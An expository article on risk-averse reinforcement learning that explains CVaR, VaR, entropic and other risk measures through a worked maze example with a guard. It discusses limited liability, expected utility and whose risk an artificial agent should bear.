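# Risk-averse objectives for reinforcement learning in stochastic environments

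## How an agent's return varies and what CVaR measures

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Its standard form ranks behaviours by their average reward. Risk-averse reinforcement learning gives bad outcomes more weight, so a rare disaster can count heavily against behaviour that usually does well. Interest in it comes from high-stakes applications. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) lists driving, robotic surgery and finance as examples. A popular measure for risk-averse ranking is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average result over the worst few percent of attempts.

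### States, policies and returns

The standard model of an agent and its environment is the Markov decision process. At each step t, the environment is in some state s_t, such as the agent's position in a maze. The agent takes an action a_t and receives a reward r_t, a number that is negative when the action is penalized, and the environment moves to a new state. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. It depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones, which is what "Markov" means.

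A policy π is a rule for acting: π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. A deterministic policy has one action for each state and takes it every time. An episode is one complete run from a starting state to an end point, and the return is the total reward that the agent collects in it:

$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a goal worth 1 point. With γ = 0.99, an agent gets a discounted return of 0.86 if it reaches the goal in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. γ can equal 1 when episodes have a known, finite length.

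Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the chance that policy π produces a particular episode τ of T steps:

$$P_\pi(\tau) = P_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

P_0 is the distribution of starting states. If the rewards are random too, their probabilities enter as further factors. The return therefore has a probability distribution that depends on the policy. The usual goal, which is risk-neutral, is to find the policy with the highest mean return, J(π) = E[R]. This goal rests on what Richard Sutton named the "reward hypothesis", that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of some reward signal. Murphy remarks that whether this is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes.

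### Where the variation comes from

Two runs of the same policy usually give different returns. Part of the difference comes from the environment. In Tetris, an example from *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021), the shape of the next piece is random, and even a player who has mastered the game cannot predict it. Such randomness in the environment is called aleatoric uncertainty, and it remains however much the agent learns. The policy also adds variation if it picks actions at random, as agents often do to explore. A designer can remove this variation. The agents of Greenberg and colleagues picked actions at random during training but always took the most probable action in testing.

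An agent new to a game does not know how the game works, and this epistemic uncertainty shrinks with experience. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) uses a coin of unknown bias to illustrate how this differs from randomness. More flips improve the estimate of the bias, but the flips themselves stay as random as before. Epistemic uncertainty makes the agent's forecast of how its returns will vary less accurate, but it does not make them vary from one episode to the next, because the environment's transition probabilities are the same whether or not the agent knows them. In *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which proposed learning the whole distribution of returns, Bellemare, Dabney and Munos also stress that this distribution describes the randomness of the agent's interaction with the environment, not uncertainty about the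 environment.

Papers use the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" differently. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) counts both the policy's and the environment's randomness as aleatoric, while Lu and colleagues classify the agent's random choices separately, as algorithmic uncertainty. Greenberg and colleagues use "epistemic" for the conditions of the environment and "aleatoric" for the agent's actions, which is nearly the reverse of common usage.

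For the purposes of risk, an environment is highly stochastic when the same policy yields widely spread returns. The natural way to judge that spread is to compare it with the gap between the average returns of competing policies. In an example that Bellemare and colleagues built for another purpose, the spread can be far larger than the gap. In the last state before the end, one action gives a reward of 0, and the other gives 1 + ε or −1 + ε with equal probability. The second action's expected return is higher by ε, so a risk-neutral agent takes it however small ε is, even though it then receives −1 + ε in half of all episodes.

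Risk matters only when returns are random. Suppose the starting state is fixed, each action leads to exactly one next state with a fixed reward, and the policy is deterministic. Every episode then has the same return c. A risk measure ρ turns a distribution of returns into one number for ranking policies. Sensible risk measures are translation-invariant, meaning that a sure bonus of c raises the number by c, or ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) + c. Setting X = 0 gives ρ(c) = ρ(0) + c, so any such measure ranks a policy with a larger constant return higher. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) lists the mean, the worst case, CVaR and several other standard measures as translation-invariant, so they all rank policies the same way in this setting. The policy must be deterministic because a random policy can make the return random even in a deterministic environment,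 a case studied in *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017).

### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Both measures depend on a risk level α, the fraction of worst episodes under consideration. The value at risk (VaR) is the α-quantile of the return, the threshold below which the worst fraction α of episodes falls. With F_R(x) for the probability that the return is at most x, *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) writes it as

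$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(R) = \min\{x : F_R(x) \ge \alpha\}$$

VaR says where the bad region begins and nothing about how bad things get inside it. The conditional value at risk is the average return over that worst fraction. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, define it for losses, as the average of the VaR over all levels up to the chosen one. For returns the formula keeps its shape:

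$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_u(R)\,du$$

At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the worst possible return. Many papers, including one by Greenberg and colleagues, use the simpler expression E[R | R ≤ VaR_α(R)]. The two agree when the return has a continuous distribution. They can differ when the return has a positive probability of exactly equaling VaR_α(R), as it does in the example below.

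There are two other ways to write CVaR, and both do real work in the theory. The first is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \max_v \left\{ v - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(v-R)_+\big] \right\}$$

where (x)₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. VaR is a value of v that attains the maximum. For any fixed v, what remains is an ordinary expectation, the average shortfall below v, and expectations are much easier to optimise than tails.

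The second, the dual form, expresses CVaR as a worst case. It is the lowest expected return that an adversary can bring about by changing the probabilities of the outcomes without multiplying any of them by more than 1/α. At α = 0.05 the limit is a factor of 20, and the adversary does best by applying that factor to the worst 5 percent of episodes, which then make up the entire distribution. Maximising CVaR is thus also a hedge against having the probabilities somewhat wrong, but it doesn't protect against outcomes wrongly given probability 0, because multiplying 0 by 20 still gives 0.

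### Two routes past a guard

Greenberg and colleagues tested their method on a maze in which the shortest path to the target crosses a zone where a guard is present with probability 0.2 in each episode. If present, the guard charges a fine drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 32, so most fines are smaller than the mean and a few are several times larger. If we ignore the maze's geometry and give the detour a fixed cost, the agent has two routes, a short one that costs nothing unless the guard is there and a long one that always costs 10. The return is the negative of the cost.

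The mean cost is 0.2 × 32 = 6.4 for the short route and 10 for the long one, so a risk-neutral agent takes the short route. The short route has the lower cost in 85 percent of episodes, but the standard deviation of its cost is 19.2, three times the mean.

For the tail, start from the probability that the short route costs more than some amount c. The guard has to be present and the fine has to exceed c, which gives 0.2·e^(−c/32). Setting this equal to α and solving for c gives the threshold:

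$$c = 32\,\ln\frac{0.2}{\alpha}\qquad(\alpha < 0.2)$$

At α = 0.05 the threshold is 32·ln 4 ≈ 44.4, so the VaR of the short route is −44.4, and one episode in twenty has a lower return. The fines are exponentially distributed with mean 32, so those above any given amount exceed it by 32 on average. The average return in the worst 5 percent of episodes is therefore −(44.4 + 32) = −76.4. The long route returns −10 in every episode, so it is much better by CVaR at this level.

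When α is above 0.2, the worst fraction α includes every episode with a guard and some without. The guarded episodes contribute 6.4 to the sum and the others contribute nothing, so the average cost over the worst fraction is 6.4/α. This average equals 10 at α = 0.64, where the preference reverses.

| Risk level α | VaR, short route | CVaR, short route | CVaR, long route | Better route by CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
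| 1 (plain average) | 0 | −6.4 | −10 | short |
| 0.64 | 0 | −10 | −10 | tie |
| 0.5 | 0 | −12.8 | −10 | long |
| 0.2 | 0 | −32 | −10 | long |
| 0.05 | −44.4 | −76.4 | −10 | long |
| 0.01 | −95.9 | −127.9 | −10 | long |

The second column shows the lump of probability at 0. Eighty percent of trips on the short route have a return of exactly 0, so the threshold is 0 for all α ≥ 0.2. Because no return exceeds 0, the simpler expression E[R | R ≤ VaR_α(R)] then averages over all episodes and gives −6.4. Under that definition, the flip would happen abruptly at α = 0.2.

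### Learning from sampled episodes

These calculations used the guard's probability and the distribution of the fine. An agent that knows the transition probabilities of a small environment can likewise compute an optimal risk-neutral policy directly. Usually the agent doesn't know them and has only the episodes it has collected. The basic method is then Monte Carlo estimation, which runs the policy K times and averages the K returns. *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that this average is an unbiased estimate of the expected return. CVaR can be estimated by sorting the returns and averaging the lowest fraction α of them.

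To improve the policy as well as judge it, one large family of methods, the policy gradient methods, treats it as a function with adjustable parameters θ, often the weights of a neural network. In the formula for P_π(τ) above, only the factors π(a | s) contain θ. The agent can therefore work out how a small change in θ would alter the probability of an episode without knowing the transition probabilities at all. After a batch of N episodes with returns R_i it makes the update

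$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(R_i-b)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$$

where η is a small step size and b a reference level, such as an estimate of the expected return. Actions from episodes that beat b become more likely, actions from the others less likely, and the agent collects a fresh batch with the new policy. In their maze Greenberg and colleagues used 400 episodes per update and 250 updates, or 100,000 episodes for one policy. The other large family estimates values instead. Q-learning, its best-known member, keeps a running estimate of the expected return of each action in each state, corrects it after every step using the reward received and the estimate for the next state, and acts by picking the action with the highest estimate.

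Either way, the agent estimates risk from its data, so its estimate is subject to epistemic uncertainty. Ten trips along the short route all miss the guard with probability 0.8¹⁰, about 11 percent. An agent with that record would estimate the CVaR of the short route as 0 for every α. Löhr and colleagues demonstrated this failure in a driving task in which agents planned a route from a fixed dataset. A short road across three hazardous cells was better on average than a safe detour, but ended in a crash in about 27 percent of drives. One agent optimised CVaR using crash probabilities estimated from the data. As long as the data contained no crash, it estimated the probability as 0 and drove through the hazardous cells. The dual form of CVaR can't correct this error, because reweighting can't raise a probability of 0. A second agent pursued the same objective but considered the whole range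 of crash probabilities compatible with the observations for each cell, and planned for the worst of them. It never crashed, however few observations it had. The experiment favoured the second agent in one respect, because every harmless cell in the dataset was well sampled. On a map with harmless roads that few drivers had tried, it would tend to avoid those roads too.

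## When the average return is the wrong goal

The argument against maximising the average return has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Policies with the same average return can differ greatly in how much their returns vary.
2. Some bad outcomes are permanent, and no later success makes up for them.
3. A deployed agent goes through one history, so it never receives the average of all the histories that might have occurred.
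4. Therefore the objective should depend on more than the mean.

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) compares three bets. The first is a coin flip that wins 10 or loses 1. The second is a coin flip that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. The third is a lottery in which one ball in a million wins about 5.5 million and every other ball loses 1. Each has an expected payoff of 4.5, so a risk-neutral agent has no preference among them. CVaR at α = 0.05 puts the large coin flip far below the others, at −1,000,001. But it scores both the small flip and the lottery at −1, so it misses a difference most people would care about, which is that the flip wins half the time and the lottery almost never does.

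The other premises, and the step to the conclusion, are more controversial.

### Repeated play and ruin

Many agents make the same kind of decision repeatedly, and over many independent repetitions their average return is close to the expected return. In the maze with the guard, the short route costs 6.4 on average and the long route always costs 10. Over 100 independent trips, the short route costs 640 on average, with a standard deviation of 192, and the long route costs 1,000. The short route ends up costing more only about 4 percent of the time (the normal approximation gives about 3 percent, but the fines are skewed). Over 1,000 trips, the chance is below one in a million. An agent that took the long route every time because of its better CVaR would almost certainly have a higher total cost than one that took the short route.

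This calculation assumes that the agent can absorb any fine and carry on. Suppose instead that any single fine above 100 destroys it. The chance of such a fine on one trip is 0.2·e^(−100/32), or about 0.0088, which looks negligible. Over 100 trips the chance of ruin is

$$1-(1-0.0088)^{100}\approx 0.59$$

so most agents that keep taking the short route never finish. If 100 agents make one trip each, by contrast, the fleet loses 0.88 agents on average and the rest carry on. Once a loss is permanent, the average over a fleet is a poor guide to what happens to one agent over time, and this is what gives the second and third premises their force.

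A defender of the mean can answer that the calculation averages over too short a period. If the designer treats the agent's whole working life as one episode, the mean accounts for the later earnings lost to ruin. The short route saves 3.6 per trip on average, so it is the better choice only while the agent's future is worth less than 3.6/0.0088, or about 410. Above that value, a risk-neutral agent takes the detour without a risk measure. This answer is good within limits, and it shows that the designer has reason to try averaging over a longer period before changing the objective.

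### Risk-neutral agents with limited resources

The longer view works only if the agent bears the whole cost of its own ruin. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, studied what happens when it doesn't. Their agents maximise expected total reward over a fixed number of rounds, and each holds a balance b, which rewards raise and losses lower. When the balance reaches zero, the process stops. A loss larger than the balance counts only up to the balance, so the agent has limited liability, much like a shareholder in a bankrupt company. The best achievable value with balance b at round t is

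$$v_t(b)=\max_a\Big\{\mathbb{E}\big[\max(-b,R_a)\big]+\sum_{b'>0}P(b'\mid b,a)\,v_{t+1}(b')\Big\}$$

where R_a is the reward from action a and b′ the next balance. The first term favours gambling, because it cuts off large losses. The second favours survival, because only a surviving agent collects later rewards.

An agent with a low balance tends to play safe when many rounds remain and to gamble when the end is near. If its balance is large enough that nothing can ruin it in the remaining rounds, the agent picks the action with the highest expected reward.

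Jarne Ornia and colleagues consider an AI assistant whose user leaves once accumulated satisfaction falls to zero. Asking the user for more detail adds 1 to satisfaction for certain. A moderate answer adds 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise subtracts 20, for a mean of 7. A very detailed answer adds 10 with probability 0.95 and otherwise subtracts 100, for a mean of 4.5. If satisfaction is 10 with one round left, neither answer can lose more than 10, so the means become 8 and 9, and the assistant gives the very detailed answer. With the same satisfaction early in a long conversation, it would ask for more detail and build trust slowly.

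The assistant's attitude to risk depends on its balance and horizon, not on a built-in preference, and can change from cautious to reckless during a single task. If the user has to bear the full loss of 100, the assistant is no longer maximising the user's average return. A heavier penalty doesn't help, because the limit on liability would cut a loss of 1,000 to 10, just as it does a loss of 100. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that if some other action shares no outcomes with the dangerous one, a large enough bonus on that other action's outcomes will reliably steer the agent away from the dangerous outcome. Here a bonus on the neutral outcome would make the assistant ask questions. If the dangerous action shares outcomes with every alternative, there is no such guarantee.

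Jarne Ornia and colleagues also gave five language models a small version of the problem. The player starts with $1 and, in each of three rounds, chooses between a sure $1 and a coin flip that wins or loses $10. The flip has a mean of zero, but it is the better opening move for a player who can't lose more than the dollar in hand, with an expected final balance of $6.88 against $6.50. Three reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the flip when given time to think, and the sure dollar when told to answer fast. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which don't reason at length before answering, took the sure dollar. With ten rounds to play, where the flip is a bad opening move, all five took the sure dollar. The researchers offer this as an illustration without statistical weight. They also told the models to maximise expected returns, so the choices are evidence that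 the models could recognise when limited losses favour the flip, but weak evidence about how they would manage another person's money.

### Putting the harm in the reward

Another objection is that bad outcomes do deserve more weight, but that this weight belongs in the reward function. On this view, if a crash is terrible, the designer should give it a large negative reward and still maximise the mean return.

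Expected-utility theory generalizes this idea. It assigns each outcome a utility and ranks options by their expected utility. A concave utility function, which rises more and more slowly, produces risk aversion. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a policy that reliably earns 5 and another that earns 11 or 0 with equal probability. The second policy has the higher mean return, 5.5, but if utility is the square root of the return, its expected utility is only 1.66, compared with 2.24 for the first.

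Von Neumann and Morgenstern justified expected utility by proving that it can represent an agent's preferences exactly when those preferences satisfy four axioms. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) restates these axioms for reinforcement learning. The preferences must cover every pair of options (completeness) and contain no cycles (transitivity). If one option ranks between two others, some lottery between those two must be exactly as good as it (continuity). The fourth axiom, independence, is the contentious one. It requires anyone who prefers A to B to also prefer a lottery between A and C to a lottery between B and C with the same odds.

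*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) gives an example showing that CVaR violates independence. At α = 0.5, a sure return of 0 has a CVaR of 0, and an even chance of −1 or 2 has a CVaR of −1, so the sure 0 is better. Now suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent gets the option it chose or a return of 2. With the sure 0, the worst half of the cases are all zeros, so the CVaR is still 0. With the gamble, the worst half contains −1 and 2 in equal parts, so the CVaR is 0.5. The gamble is now better, even though the coin gives both options the same chance of being replaced by a return of 2.

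A strict believer in the axioms would reject CVaR for this reason, but people's own choices often break the same axiom. In a problem that the economist Maurice Allais devised, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Both options contain an 89 percent chance of $1 million. When an 89 percent chance of nothing replaces that common part, most people switch to the gamble. No assignment of utilities to the sums of money accounts for both choices. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude from such evidence that expected utility describes people badly, but this doesn't settle whether the people or the axioms are at fault.

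A designer who accepts the axioms and wants a concave utility of the total return still faces a technical obstacle. The reward hypothesis, as usually read, requires a Markov reward, one that depends only on the current step. Under the square-root utility, a gain of 9 raises utility from 0 to 3 for an agent that has nothing yet, but from 4 to 5 for an agent that already has 16. The reward for the same gain would therefore have to be 3 in one history and 1 in the other. A function of the current state and action can't do that unless the total so far can be worked out from the state.

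Bowling and colleagues found the exact condition that a Markov reward needs on top of the four axioms. Take two possible futures A and B, and put the same step t in front of each. The difference in utility between them may shrink, but only by a factor γ(t) that doesn't depend on what the futures are:

$$u(t\cdot A)-u(t\cdot B)=\gamma(t)\,\big[u(A)-u(B)\big]$$

The square root fails this test. If every future first gains 9, the gap between a total of 16 and a total of 0 falls from 4 to 2, while the gap between 10,000 and 16 only falls from 96 to 95. The exponential utility u(R) = 1 − e^(−λR), where λ > 0 sets the degree of risk aversion, passes when rewards are non-negative and undiscounted:

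$$1-e^{-\lambda(r+x)}=(1-e^{-\lambda r})+e^{-\lambda r}\,(1-e^{-\lambda x})$$

Here r is the reward of the first step and x is the total reward after it. The first term on the right acts as a new reward for the step, and e^(−λr) acts as its discount factor. *Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models* (2025) uses the same property to turn a sum of rewards into a product. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) proves that step-by-step planning can exactly optimise only one narrow class of objectives in undiscounted problems of fixed length. Ávila Pires and colleagues identify this class as the exponential utilities.

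Skalse and Abate keep the discount factor fixed, as most practitioners do. They show that if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and the returns of two reward functions put all conceivable trajectories in the same order, one return must be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. It follows that no Markov reward has a return equal to the exponential, power, logarithmic or quadratic utility of the original return.

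The phrase "all conceivable trajectories" includes ones that the environment makes impossible. In an environment shaped like a tree, where only one path leads to each state, each state determines the whole history that led to it, and a suitable reward exists for any utility. Skalse and Abate reply that a designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment to write that reward, and that it would not work in any other environment. Their reply is persuasive for an agent that must learn in an unfamiliar environment, but less so for a warehouse robot with a known floor plan. For finite environments that the designer knows, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) provides efficient algorithms that decide whether a Markov reward can express a given task and construct one if it can.

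Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly, since training seldom finds the best one. If the designer only needs one particular policy to be optimal, some Markov reward will achieve this as long as the policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. But the best risk-averse policy may not meet these conditions. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between an action that gives 0 and one that gives 1. Its objective is the mean return minus a penalty on the variance. Always choosing 1 gives a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a return of exactly 1, which is better if the penalty exceeds 2 per unit of variance. If the agent's state doesn't record the first reward, the agent can't follow this policy, and no Markov reward makes the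 policy optimal.

The remedy is to put the record into the state. Ávila Pires and colleagues add a running total of past rewards, which they call stock. For an undiscounted task with utility f, the agent then receives the reward

$$\tilde r_{t+1}=f(c_{t+1})-f(c_t)$$

where c_t is the total so far. These increments add up to f(final total) − f(initial total), so maximising their expected sum is the same as maximising expected utility. Discounting narrows the choice of f, because the passage of time rescales the total. The average shortfall below a target survives the change, but exponential utility doesn't. Objectives that are not expected utilities remain out of reach of any reward, even with the larger state. One of them is the natural safety requirement that the return must never be negative. CVaR is another, though for each fixed v in the formula of the previous section it reduces to an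 expected shortfall, and methods that track a budget exploit this.

Adding the running total of rewards to the state increases the number of states. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) points out that the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. In practice, the number is often much smaller. If every reward is a whole number from 0 to 10, an episode of 100 steps has at most 1,001 possible totals.

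Avoiding irreversible harm can also be hard to express as a reward. Skalse and Abate discuss instructions such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". The agent must be able to return, whether or not it ever does. In any one environment, a designer can list the states with no way back and penalise them. But those states depend on how the environment works, so no single reward function expresses the instruction in all environments.

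Putting the harm in the reward is possible for many utilities if the agent keeps track of its total reward, but impossible for some objectives. The designer must also set the numbers well. Ávila Pires and colleagues cite an audit by Knox and colleagues (2023) of published reward functions for self-driving cars. Even under the most risk-averse of these functions, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States and still count as acceptable. But the audit gives little support to risk measures either, because CVaR at α = 0.05 multiplies the weight of a crash by at most 20, far too little to correct a penalty so far off.

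### Whose risk

The repeated-play argument looks different to the owner of one agent than to the company that built a million. The underlying question is on whose behalf an artificial agent decides, which the philosopher Thoma calls the moral proxy problem in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*. The agent might act for its user, who faces a single gamble, or for a designer or regulator, who settles thousands at once.

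One of her examples is an automated rescue centre that can send its only team to one of two accidents. At one, the team will save one person for certain. At the other, it has a 50 percent chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody, so the gamble saves 1.5 people on average. Thoma argues that many people would choose the certain rescue, and that this is neither irrational nor immoral. Diminishing utility can't explain the choice if every life counts the same, so the people who make it are averse to risk in value itself. But if a designer is setting the policy for 100 independent emergencies like this, insisting on the safe option seems unreasonable, because gambling every time saves 150 people on average and has less than a 0.5 percent chance of saving fewer than the certain 100.

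She gets the same result for a self-driving car. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3 percent chance of killing a stumbling pedestrian. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1 percent chance of killing two people in another car. A driver might stay in the lane to rule out killing two people. Across 100,000 such situations, staying kills 300 people on average. Changing lanes kills 200 on average, and the chance that it kills more than 250 is only about 0.7 percent.

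The aggregate view supports risk neutrality less strongly when the gamble's average advantage is small. Thoma also considers a rescue gamble with a 34 percent chance of saving three people, which on average saves barely more than the certain rescue. Over 100 emergencies, this gamble still has a 46 percent chance of saving fewer people than the certain rescue. By the normal approximation, that chance falls below 0.5 percent only after more than 30,000 emergencies.

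The examples also assume that the gambles are independent, but copies of the same software in similar surroundings may well fail together. Suppose 100 agents run the maze on the same day, and the guard is either there for all of them or for none. The average total cost of the short route is still 640, but the chance that the total exceeds the long route's 1,000 rises from 4 percent to 20 percent, because all 100 agents meet the guard on the same day. A designer has good reason to be risk-neutral about many small independent losses, but much less reason when one fault can affect the whole fleet.

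Both answers to the proxy problem have drawbacks. If agents act for their users, Thoma suggests that they may need adjustable risk settings, just as some authors want adjustable ethics settings for self-driving cars. This respects reasonable disagreement about risk but leads to more deaths in the aggregate. If agents act for designers, aggregate outcomes improve, but users are subject to choices they would not have made, and companies or governments gain control over decisions that individuals used to make. Sharing the responsibility doesn't remove the conflict, since the agent still needs one policy.

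In a Rethink Priorities report funded by OpenAI, Clatterbuck and colleagues apply the question to agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out complex actions with little supervision. They offer two models, the proxy agent and the off-the-shelf tool. A proxy agent copies its user's attitude to risk. For example, two users might each like a popular restaurant more than twice as much as a dull one and have a 50 percent chance of getting a table there. One may want an assistant that tries for the popular restaurant, while the other may want one that books the dull one. An off-the-shelf tool has a risk attitude that its developer sets or tightly limits, which may be preferable where a reckless user could harm others. Both models concern systems that pursue the right goals, and are separate from the idea of using risk aversion as a safeguard against systems that don't.

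The proxy model also requires finding out the user's attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues report that people's choices in hypothetical gambles don't predict their actual choices, and that different ways of asking give inconsistent results. They propose starting by sorting users into a few general risk classes. Thoma mentions a principle, defended by the philosopher Lara Buchak, that an agent choosing for someone whose attitude is unknown should adopt the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable.

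## Ways to measure risk and how they disagree

A risk-averse agent can use any of several risk measures, including VaR and CVaR, and different measures can rank the same two policies in opposite orders. A policy's score is the number a measure assigns to it, and a higher score is better.

### Variance, exponentials and the worst case

Mean minus variance, which the economist Harry Markowitz made the basis of portfolio choice in 1952, subtracts a penalty for spread:

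$$\mathrm{MV}_\lambda(R)=\mathbb{E}[R]-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(R)$$

The number λ is the amount subtracted from the score for each unit of variance. Variance grows with good surprises as well as bad ones, so the agent can reject an option that is never worse than the alternative. Suppose it can have 0 for certain or an even chance of 0 and 100. The gamble has a mean of 50 and a variance of 2,500, so at λ = 0.05 it scores 50 − 125 = −75, and the agent turns it down. With a smaller λ, the agent still refuses the gamble if the prize is large enough, because an even chance of 0 and x scores below 0 whenever x exceeds 2/λ.

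The entropic risk measure takes the expected exponential utility of the return and converts it back into units of reward:

$$\mathrm{Ent}_\beta(R)=-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta R}\big]$$

The result is the sure return that the agent would find exactly as good as the random one. For small β it is close to the mean minus β/2 times the variance. As β grows, the worst outcomes dominate. For the short route through the maze, where the guard's fines average 32, the formula gives

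$$\mathrm{Ent}_\beta(R)=-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\Big(0.8+\frac{0.2}{1-32\beta}\Big)\qquad(\beta<1/32)$$

At β = 0.02 this is −15.2, clearly worse than the long route's −10, whereas the variance approximation gives −10.1 and makes the routes look nearly equal. From β = 1/32 upward the score is −∞, because the weight on a fine of size c grows like e^(βc), at least as fast as its probability shrinks, which is like e^(−c/32). The score remains sensitive to very rare fines even when fines have a limit, as real ones do. At β = 0.04, it is −107 with fines capped at 500 and −217 with fines capped at 1,000, although the two versions of the maze differ only in fines that occur about once in 30 million trips.

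Entropic value at risk (EVaR) replaces the coefficient β with a risk level α. Ni and Lai, in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with φ-Divergence-Risk*, give its formula for costs, which for returns becomes

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(R)=\sup_{\beta>0}\Big\{\mathrm{Ent}_\beta(R)-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}\Big\}$$

At α = 1 it equals the mean, and at every level it is at most as high as CVaR.

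The worst case is the lowest possible return, however improbable. An agent that maximized it would take the detour even if the guard appeared once in a billion trips. CVaR and EVaR approach the worst case as α goes to 0, and the entropic measure does so as β goes to infinity.

| Measure | Setting | Short route | Long route | Short route is better when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | none | −6.4 | −10 | always |
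| Mean minus variance | λ = 0.05 | −24.8 | −10 | λ < 0.0098 |
| Entropic | β = 0.02 | −15.2 | −10 | β < 0.0125 |
| VaR | α = 0.05 | −44.4 | −10 | α > 0.146 |
| CVaR | α = 0.05 | −76.4 | −10 | α > 0.64 |
| EVaR | α = 0.05 | −141.3 | −10 | α > 0.986 |
| Worst case | none | −∞ | −10 | never |

A risk level therefore means little without knowing which measure it belongs to. At α = 0.5, VaR favours the short route, while CVaR and EVaR favour the long one. At α = 0.8, VaR and CVaR both favour the short route, and only EVaR favours the long one.

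VaR does not depend on how bad the outcomes below its threshold are. An agent that maximises VaR at α = 0.25 takes the short route even if the fine is a million, because the threshold stays at 0. It will also accept far larger losses in its rare failures for a slightly better result at the threshold.

### Coherence

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have, and called a measure with all four coherent. In terms of returns they are:

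- Monotonicity. If one return is at least as high as another in every outcome, its score is at least as high.
- Translation invariance. A sure bonus of c raises the score by c.
- Positive homogeneity. Doubling every return doubles the score, and likewise for any other positive factor.
- Subadditivity. Combining two returns creates no extra risk, so the score of their sum is at least the sum of their scores. (The name comes from measures of loss, where the inequality runs the other way.)

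CVaR, EVaR, the worst case and the plain mean are all coherent. Mean minus variance satisfies only translation invariance. It violates monotonicity because it scores the free gamble below declining it. It also fails the last two conditions because doubling the returns quadruples the variance.

The entropic measure is monotone and translation-invariant but lacks the other two properties. If two robots always travel the short route together and pay identical fines, each scores −15.2 alone at β = 0.02, but their total return, with fines twice as large, scores −∞. The right β also depends on the unit of reward. A designer who switches from dollars to cents has to divide β by 100 to keep the same preferences.

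For independent returns, entropic scores add up. At β = 0.02, a hundred independent trips score about −1,520 by the short route and −1,000 by the detour, and the ratio is the same for any number of trips. An agent using this objective therefore always prefers the detour, even though independent fines average out over many trips. CVaR reflects this averaging. At α = 0.05, it favours the detour for a single trip but the short route for the total of 1,000 trips, with scores of about −7,650 for the short route (by the normal approximation) and −10,000 for the detour.

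VaR fails only subadditivity. Suppose a machine loses 100 with probability 0.04 and otherwise loses nothing. At α = 0.05 its VaR is 0. With two independent machines, the probability of at least one loss is 1 − 0.96² = 0.0784, which exceeds α, so the VaR of their total is −100, worse than the sum of their separate VaRs, which is 0. CVaR gives −80 for one machine and −103 for the pair, which is better than the sum of −160.

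How often this matters is open to dispute. *Subadditivity re–examined*, a discussion paper from the Financial Markets Group, studied such violations in theory and in simulations and found that VaR is subadditive in most practical applications. It concludes that coherence alone is no reason to adopt a more complicated measure. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) identifies a case where the choice hardly matters. If returns follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then at α = 0.05 the VaR is μ − 1.64σ and the CVaR is μ − 2.06σ. Among options with the same mean, both measures pick the one with the smallest σ, as does mean minus variance. Returns are close to this case when they add up many small independent rewards, but far from it when the agent risks a rare disaster. The defence of VaR is weakest there, because VaR does not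 measure the size of the disaster even when it is subadditive.

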